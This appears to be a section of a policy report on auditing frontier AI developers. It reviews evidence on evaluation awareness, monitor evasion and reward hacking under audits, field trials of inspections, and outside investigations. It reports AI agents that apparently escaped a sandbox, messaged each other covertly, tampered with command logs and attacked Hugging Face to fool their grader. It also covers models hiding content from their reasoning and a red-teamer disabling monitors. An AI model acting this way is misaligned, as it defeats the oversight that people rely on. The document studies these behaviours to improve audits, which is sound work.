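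Test awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they suspected a test in 57 to 84 percent of test runs, compared with 5 to 24 percent of real ones.

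The model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded 61 percent of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because it then took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. Test awareness can therefore raise the false alarm rate as well as lower the detection rate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a distorted test may be good enough for comparing models, even if it can't establish whether one of them is safe enough.

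*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's tools linked the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say whether those choices became better or worse, so outside readers cannot correct the audit's conclusions.

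AISI found a similar trend when it tested models before release. In 96 percent of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

Auditors can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method is also becoming less reliable. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to. The tests did not show how often models do this without being told to.

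AISI also measured how often a monitor that saw only a model's actions missed an escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Researchers tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. When they told it to escape from the weakest simulated sandbox, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

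*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May. A detection rate measured on last year's models may therefore overstate the rate for this year's.

### From planted problems to a real developer

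Goyal and colleagues' classifiers for the first two tasks had five inputs and fewer than 60 internal units. Their language models were much larger, but the researchers had told them to lie, and the lies were short answers to simple questions. A frontier model that misleads its users during a long task may leave different traces.

The detectors also learned from examples with known answers. An auditor looking for a hidden objective has no confirmed cases from the same model, so it must train on planted ones and hope that they resemble the real problem. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 suggests how much worse its detector may perform as a result. Goyal and colleagues point out that a better detector might achieve more with the same resources, so in that respect their scores are lower limits, but only for the problems they planted.

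No developer in these experiments tried to evade detection. A real one might learn which internal layer the auditor reads and train the model so that this layer shows nothing suspicious, or withhold the examples that would help the auditor most. The deterrence formula requires the detection rate against a developer that takes such steps, and none of the experiments measures it.

A regulator could better estimate how often auditors find problems in frontier models by having an independent team plant problems in copies of a developer's current model and mix them with clean copies before the auditors arrive. The share of planted problems that the auditors found would be the detection rate, and the share of clean copies that they flagged would be the false alarm rate. About 60 copies with planted problems would be enough to measure a detection rate near 80% to within ten percentage points.

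## Experiments on audit frequency, penalties and auditor pay

A regulator who knows the detection rate still doesn't know how developers will react to inspections. If developers care only about average outcomes, as the deterrence formula assumes, auditing 2 percent of reports with a fine of 50 should deter as well as auditing 20 percent with a fine of 5 (Becker's trade-off). Researchers have tested predictions of this kind on language models, laboratory volunteers, taxpayers, villages, workplaces and factories.

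### Language models trained under audit

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained a small model to score well with an automated grader that could not check facts. The model learned whatever the grader rewarded. Under one grader, it invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and towns in its answers to at least 97 percent of test questions.

The researchers then audited some of the answers during training. In an audit, two better graders replaced the original score with their own, and the researchers penalized the model if the original grader had overrated the answer by more than a set tolerance. The audit probability times the size of the penalty was the same at all three random audit rates. Afterwards, two other language models judged how often the trained model's answers were better than those it gave before this training.

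| Answers audited | Fine | Win rate | Share of the original grader's score gain not backed by quality | Percentage points gained per 10,000 audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.666 | 0.41 | – |
| 2%, random | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 5%, random | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 | 2.8 |
| 20%, random | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 | 0.8 |
| 8.2%, targeted | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 | 2.6 |

Rare audits with heavy fines halved exploitation of the grader but hardly improved the answers. Raising the audit rate from 2 to 5 percent improved the win rate by 3.7 percentage points. Raising it further to 20 percent added only half a point, less than the variation among the three training runs at 5 percent.

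The rare fines failed partly because of how models learn. When a large fine was imposed, a few fined answers dominated that training step, and in the other steps the model learned nothing from the threat. A company's managers, unlike the model, can learn the schedule of fines by reading it. Frequent audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, a benefit separate from deterrence. Auditing 5 percent of answers raised the win rate by 1.4 points without a fine and 4.3 points with one, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. Wang and colleagues did not test audits without fines at 20 percent.

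The targeted audits picked answers that the original grader scored much higher than a second grader did. They produced the best answers of any partial audit, but the two graders disagreed more as training went on, so they covered 8.2 percent of answers instead of the planned 5 percent. Random selection did as well per audit. A small cluster of answers fell just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, although this could be due to chance.

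Targeting made a far bigger difference in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The models wrote computer programs that had to pass a test that took few resources to run, and about a quarter of the answers were already cheating it when the experiment began. A stronger test could expose the cheating but took more resources. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and training rewarded each answer according to how much it outscored the others. A cheating answer therefore earned the most reward when the other answers failed, so the researchers first audited the problems with the fewest passing answers.

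With no audits, 53 percent of answers involved cheating by the end of training. With random audits of a third of the passing answers, between 36 and 56 percent still did. Targeted audits with the same budget rule and penalty brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. They also needed about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped.

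Targeted audits still worked when cut to 20 percent of passing answers, with less than 0.3 percent cheating at the end. At 10 percent they failed because they caught too few cheats to outweigh the rewards going to the rest, and cheating ended at 40 percent in one run and 45 percent in another. Two other ways of correcting the scores kept cheating below 1 percent at the same audit rate, in one run each. A much heavier penalty at 10 percent worked only for a while. Cheating fell to 2 percent, climbed back to 10 percent, and reached 45 percent soon after the researchers extended the training.

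The penalty mattered as well as the choice of which problems to audit. When a caught cheat received only the score of a failed answer, cheating remained in 46 percent of answers with audits of the problems with the fewest passes, and in 42 percent with audits of random problems.

These experiments differ greatly from a regulator's audits of a company. The models had 1 to 4 billion parameters, went through thousands of audits in a few hours, and changed slightly after each batch of answers. They could not plan ahead or hire a lawyer, as a company can. Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger test is always right. Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators, and their results are most directly useful to a developer deciding how to check its own training. The results also give a regulator some reason to doubt that a penalty nobody has seen applied will influence an organisation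 that learns mainly from experience.

### People in inspection games

In the simplest inspection game, a heavier penalty makes inspectors check less often and leaves the number of offences unchanged. Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker tested this prediction with volunteers in two laboratory experiments, published in 2009 as *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Heavier penalties reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but they also reduced offences, because offenders responded directly to the penalty instead of working out that inspections would become rarer.

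This supports raising penalties, provided that the inspection rate is fixed so that officials cannot use the higher penalty as a reason to inspect less. The effect could be weaker on a frontier developer than on volunteers, because a company with a legal department is more likely to notice that an agency has stopped inspecting, and so to behave as the theory predicts.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their adjustable rewards on a pair of AI models, one writing code and the other checking it. The rewards reduced made-up or faulty answers by up to 52 percent compared with the best alternative training methods and, on a separate programming test, by 32 percent compared with fixed rewards. When the researchers trained the code-writing model alone, it ended up declining to answer almost everything. If regulators set high penalties for mistakes and nobody rewards correct answers, a developer may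 likewise stop reporting uncertain findings, or stop looking for them.

### Field trials of audits and inspections

The Danish tax trial in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Henrik Kleven and colleagues, 2011) comes closest to directly testing the threat of an audit. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of it.

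Both past audits and the letters made people declare more of the income that only they reported. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and banks also reported, because people hid almost none of it. The trial suggests that the threat of an audit could make developers' accounts of their own safety tests more truthful, and that independent records could remove much of the need for that threat.

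In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Some villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine their project, up from the usual chance of about 4 percent. Olken had engineers dig up samples of the finished roads and estimate what the roads should have cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced the share of spending unaccounted for by 8 percentage points, and Olken estimated that the benefits exceeded the cost.

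A good deal of money still went missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Audited projects also gave more jobs to relatives of local officials, a favour that auditors were less likely to punish. This is evidence of the effort shifting that the models of evidence requests predict. Misconduct was also much harder to deter than the formula implies, since raising the audit probability 25-fold removed only part of the problem.

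California's workplace safety agency inspects some firms in dangerous industries at random. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Their 2012 paper, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, found that inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. They estimated that an inspection saved about $355,000 in claims and lost pay over five years, and they found no sign of harm to jobs or sales. The inspections could help employers who had not realised that their workplaces were dangerous, as well as those who had cut corners on purpose, so the study is more relevant to honest mistakes by AI developers than a tax trial is.

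The main evidence that extra inspections can achieve little comes from the heavily industrial Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of factories, and required the extra visits to be random. Compliance rose only slightly.

The regulator had already been sending most of its inspectors to the factories it suspected. Half of all factories received less than one visit a year, while the ones it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. The extra random visits found fewer extreme polluters, which were the factories the regulator punished most severely. The trial did not compare equal numbers of random and targeted inspections, so Duflo and colleagues simulated that comparison using a model fitted to the trial. They estimate that inspections chosen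 by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. They also conclude that the regulator knew too little about which factories were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

Random inspections helped in California but did little in Gujarat. One likely reason is that an ordinary Californian employer had faults worth fixing and could expect a penalty for them, whereas an ordinary Gujarati factory slightly over the limit had little reason to expect one. Targeting helps more when the inspector has better information. Li and colleagues had excellent information about where cheating was most beneficial, while the information used in Wang and colleagues' study became less useful as the model changed.

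A regulator can visit all five frontier developers, so its choice is which claims to check at each one. The Gujarat result supports spending most of the inspection budget on claims that look doubtful. Some checks should still be random, because a developer can probably disguise a false claim more easily than a factory can make itself look cleaner.

Fines may deter violations more than extra inspections do. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied the enforcement of US water-pollution rules and found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. An additional inspection had much less effect, and non-monetary penalties had no detectable effect. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed when regulators began issuing fines. Many studies of crime and regulation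 also find fewer offences when punishment becomes more likely or more severe, according to *Certainty of Punishment*.

A regulator that oversees only five AI developers has an advantage, because news of a fine would spread quickly among them. But until it catches and fines one, the developers have only its word that it will impose fines.

### Paying auditors for accuracy

More inspections help little if the inspectors file false reports. Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a yearly audit, and the factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. The formal safeguards were strong. An auditor could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could lose it for filing an inaccurate report.

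Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these safeguards had failed. Independent engineers measured the same pollutants again and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of the original readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than it cost to take all the required samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

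The trial covered 473 factories for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned the auditors at random and paid them from a common pool.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
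- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories responded by reducing pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones.

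The fee rose by about 21,000 rupees (roughly $420) per audit, and the repeat measurements cost extra. The trial cannot show which changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Some of the changes probably depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings, and if factories still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped, but that evidence does not come from random assignment.

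The two Gujarat experiments ran at the same time and with the same regulator. Doubling the number of visits achieved little, while making existing audits truthful reduced pollution. The experiments measured success differently, so their effects are not directly comparable, but together they suggest fixing auditors' incentives before paying for more audits. Truthful audits also had consequences in Gujarat because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. They would probably have changed much less if the regulator had never acted on them.

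### Bounties or conditional fees

The Gujarat auditors received their fee whether or not they found a violation. Bova et al. (2024) use a model in *Both eyes open* to argue that it would be a mistake for a regulator to pay only for the violations that auditors catch. A regulator might prefer that arrangement because it would pay nothing for an audit that found no violations.

In the model, the government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones, and a good audit costs the auditor 1 more than a useless one. AI companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how safely to behave, and many of them behave safely only when the auditor is good. A good auditor paid by bounty therefore finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses 1, while a useless auditor loses nothing. Auditors stop investing in good methods, and companies become unsafe again. Larger bounties do not help, because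 a good auditor still finds no violations and so collects no bounty.

The alternative is to pay every auditor a fee and take it back if the government finds that the auditor missed unsafe behaviour. With a fee of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies behave safely keeps 0.2, while a useless auditor whose companies misbehave ends up with nothing. In the simulations, auditors often choose to be good under this rule, but some companies remain unsafe.

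Bounties looked much better in the inspection game, where a reward of 1,000 for each exposed lie reduced lying to 3.4 percent of unsafe developers. The results differ because developers in the inspection game have to act without knowing whether the auditor will check, so there are always a few lies left to find, while developers in Bova et al.'s model see the auditor's quality first and adjust. A bounty is therefore more likely to work if auditors can keep their methods secret, but large developers would probably learn within a year or two which auditors are good.

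The weakness of the conditional fee is that the government must discover what the auditors missed. If it discovers only one miss in ten, a useless auditor keeps its fee nine times out of ten, so the fee has to be more than ten times the extra cost of a good audit. If good work costs $500,000 more, the regulator would have to pay over $5 million per audit. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes, because a bad auditor could collect fees for many years before an accident exposed it.

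Repeating some of the auditor's work, as in Gujarat, solves part of this problem. Suppose an AI auditor reports 50 results and falsifies five of them. If the regulator re-runs ten chosen at random, and a re-run always exposes a false result, it has a 69 percent chance of catching at least one. The fee then needs to be only about 1.45 times the extra cost of good work, or $725,000 in the example. The regulator needs its own engineers and access to the model to re-run tests. Re-runs would still not reveal a danger that the auditor had no test for.

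Bova et al. assume 50 AI companies and 50 auditors. Reducing the number of auditors to about ten makes no difference, but reducing the number of companies to about ten weakens the benefits of paying auditors, and there are fewer frontier companies than that. Some details of the Gujarat scheme would also work badly with so few firms. Ranking auditors by accuracy makes little sense if there are only three, and one of them may be the only firm able to examine a particular kind of model. It would be more practical to pay auditors for accuracy against a fixed standard and to assign them at random from those with the right skills.

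### A few developers and rare harms

An effect that is impressive in a field trial may be too small to justify trusting developers' reports when the harm is catastrophic. Suppose every unsafe developer lies at first, and a new audit scheme reduces false "safe" reports by 80 percent, as the Gujarat scheme did for false pollution readings. In the main example, trusting the reports would then lose 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 on average, much less than the 9 lost by blocking everyone. If a wrongful approval lost 1,000, trusting the reports would lose 20, and the regulator should still block. For the worst risks, the regulator would need both better incentives for auditors and tests good enough to catch most of the remaining lies.

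A regulator of frontier AI also could not repeat these trials by counting catastrophes. If five developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing one every year, there would be one every 20 years on average. Halving the risk would change that to one every 40 years, and nobody could detect the difference in time to act on it. The field trials worked because injuries, pollution and missing money are common and easy to count.

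False test results are easier to count, so a regulator could run a trial on claims instead of companies. Suppose each of the five developers reports 100 results. The regulator picks half of each developer's results at random and announces that it will re-run those and may re-run the others. It then re-runs all 500. If 8 of the 250 results in the first group are false and 25 of the 250 in the second, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, as long as the false results are spread across developers. If most come from one company, the trial provides little evidence about the other four. The difference may also overstate the benefit of guaranteed checks, because a developer could move its misreporting to the results it hopes nobody will re-run.

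## Case reports and legal rules from audits of AI developers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate. They published enough about their access, data and mistakes to compare a real audit with the models and experiments.

### The Hugging Face investigation

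OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the program that would score them.

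Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

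A regulator would probably have started with the safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. Responders traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to ExploitGym agents, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stressed that OpenAI detected the later intrusion only on 19 July, about a week after it happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled an earlier outage in July had not grasped what the message board meant. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings as OpenAI's adviser, but the three researchers had no mandate to ask why the early warnings led to so little action.

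OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the researchers relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out that this set might be incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The researchers then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

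This check against selective reporting takes little effort, and other auditors could use it whenever they have two records of the same events, though it would not expose a developer that had edited both. The extra visits also corrected mistakes. Until the third, the researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent that had been directing hundreds of others.

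The investigators could not query the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again or do something worse. According to METR's proposals, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

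At least 96 transcripts showed a different command from the one the agent had run, because the agents had learned to tamper with the system that carried out their commands. The researchers found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but could not rule out subtler uses. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades of evidence, only the operator or the provider can falsify a provider's logs unnoticed. An auditor should now also check whether the AI system itself can alter them.

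The three researchers had far too much text to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had made up about 5 percent of the attackers. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained errors that the researchers missed for some time and often reflected the point of view of the agent under review. They saw no sign that the model lied to them, but doubted they would have noticed. They also thought they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without it.

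OpenAI could redact anything in the report that was not already public. The private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. In a footnote, they admitted that they made some editorial judgements partly to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

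### A safety case reviewed from outside

Outsiders can review a safety case without visiting the company if the developer publishes it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers worked from public documents, except that DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

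DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both.

The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns. They then worked out what the case was supposed to cover, checked the logic of each branch, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and looked for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote the strongest arguments they could for the opposite conclusion. Two of them also tried a formal method of weighing the evidence, which they found helpful as an exercise, though its results were of no direct use.

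The most basic gap was that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the model's release, whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case did not specify what future behaviour would invalidate it, even though developers deliberately improve some of the abilities it assumed were missing.

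The reviewers' most serious objection was to the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this claim that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited two accidents. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes because of bad code. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike update is a good counterexample because a single change went through normal channels and did enormous damage without anyone needing to hide anything.

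The reviewers ran no tests on the model. They showed that the argument did not establish its conclusion, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Google had released the model long before they finished. DeepMind could have settled several of their points by answering questions. The reviewers recommend that future reviewers obtain the purpose of the case, its definitions, a description of the system and its users, the conditions under which the case expires, and the developer's own hazard analysis.

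### Reviews by METR

An auditor can find a developer's evidence inadequate and still agree with its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The argument relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR judged that Anthropic's evidence did not support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

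The review would not have changed a regulator's decision about that model, so it had little value as a one-time source of information. It was more useful as a check on how Anthropic reaches its conclusions.

METR has also assessed whole companies. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored the models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without permission on a small scale, but not to make such an operation hard to shut down.

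The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. If a company with a worrying result had withdrawn, readers would have seen a reassuring report about the rest. METR also avoided making some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

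One part of the work needed much closer access. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile AI model. He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes. METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically rather than check a model once at release, because the risk it studies comes from models that companies use internally.

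### What these audits cost

The Hugging Face researchers took no fee, but they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, or roughly $300 per transcript. The credits were worth as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire AAL-1 audit to cost. The Hugging Face researchers spent six days on site and published four weeks after they started. The DeepMind review took about four person-months and needed no special access. METR began its four-company assessment in February and published it in May.

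There are no public figures for the costs developers complain about most. OpenAI has not put a price on the time of the nine researchers who answered questions, and METR's summary of its four-company report gives neither a budget nor the hours company staff spent on it. None of these reviews recorded a delayed release, but all concerned models already in use or past events, so they are very little evidence of how long an audit before release would delay it.

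Government figures are budgets for whole agencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the June 2026 draft of a federal AI bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. If CAISI spent it all on auditing five frontier developers, that would be $20 million each, but the money would also have to pay for standards, research and the licensing of private auditors.

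Financial auditing offers a rough cost comparison. Dean Ball estimates in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, that public companies pay on average less than 0.1 percent of their revenue for an audit. He got this figure mainly by having an AI model analyse official filings. At that rate, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would pay up to $5 million a year, which is about what Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their higher levels to cost. However, accountants have had much longer to standardise their work.

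### Laws, pledges and drafts

Most of the rules that would require audits in the United States are still proposals.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What triggers an audit | What auditors may demand | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Nothing | No audit; developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | No auditor required | Up to $1 million per violation |
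| EU AI Act | Law | Inadequate information from the developer, or a suspected systemic risk | Documents; access to the model, including source code | The Commission chooses, and may appoint outside experts | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Connecticut pilot | Law | A developer's request for certification | Depends on the approved verifier | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | None for staying out; certification helps in court |
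| White House Accord | Pledge | Deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring an auditor | Not specified | The developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill, since revised | Every year for large developers; continuous for the largest | For the largest, unredacted records at any time | The developer; the largest must use a federally licensed verifier | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
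| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Plan to release an advanced model | Government evaluation | A federal regulator | Refusal of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Continuous presence | Access for evaluators placed inside the company | The government | Liability for unintended harm to others; government can block models |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026, replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Reportedly every six months | "Sufficient access" to company materials | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Up to $1 million per day |

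Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission normally asks for information first. It can then evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 101 sets the fines. The Commission can choose which developers to evaluate but does not have to evaluate any, so the temptation to skip inspections remains.

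California's SB 53 grants no such power. Early versions of SB 53 and of New York's similar RAISE Act required audits, but legislators removed those provisions before passing the bills. SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported under SB 53, which covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The June federal draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident, so either might have covered the breach.

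Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and it was referred to committee on the 23rd (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes two tiers of audit requirements. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

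The table gives the terms as of July. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. The same article is the source for the MONITOR and SAFE AI rows. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls for the six companies that signed the White House Accord are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

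The fines differ more than they appear to in the table. Suppose an audit always follows release and detects 80 percent of false reports, and the developer keeps whatever it gained by releasing early. The fine then deters lies worth up to 80 percent of its amount. Under SB 53, that limit would be $0.8 million per violation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted 180 days could cost $180 million, so the limit would be $144 million. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's limit would be €480 million. An early release that won a large share of the market could be worth more than any of these limits. The regulator would then need the power to stop the release as well as to fine the company.

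### The dispute over access and independence

Developers resist deep access because it may expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues consider this concern reasonable, since outsiders have used even ordinary queries to copy a model's abilities or extract its training data. OpenAI protected its secrets by keeping the investigators on its premises and reviewing what they published, but still let them read the agents' unedited reasoning. This suggests that secrecy is a better reason to control publication than to refuse access. Supervised visits do less to address worries about delay, because they take up the time of the staff who know most about the model.

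Safety advocates complain that auditors see too little and depend on the companies they audit. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. AI Frontiers criticises letting developers choose and pay their verifiers. The FRONTIER Act includes this arrangement, which the Gujarat trial suggests is a serious risk.

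Supporters of licensed verifiers reply that the government can take away a bad verifier's licence. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting verifiers compete and improve their methods instead of writing one test into law. Under the bill, a government watchdog would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But neither official summary mentions routine repeat tests like those in Gujarat, and careless work could go unnoticed without them. The June draft would also have protected verifiers from claims for losses caused by the models they had audited, removing another reason to be thorough.

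The government could run the audits itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private industry built from scratch. But it warns that requiring developers to pass an assessment before release would be effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up.

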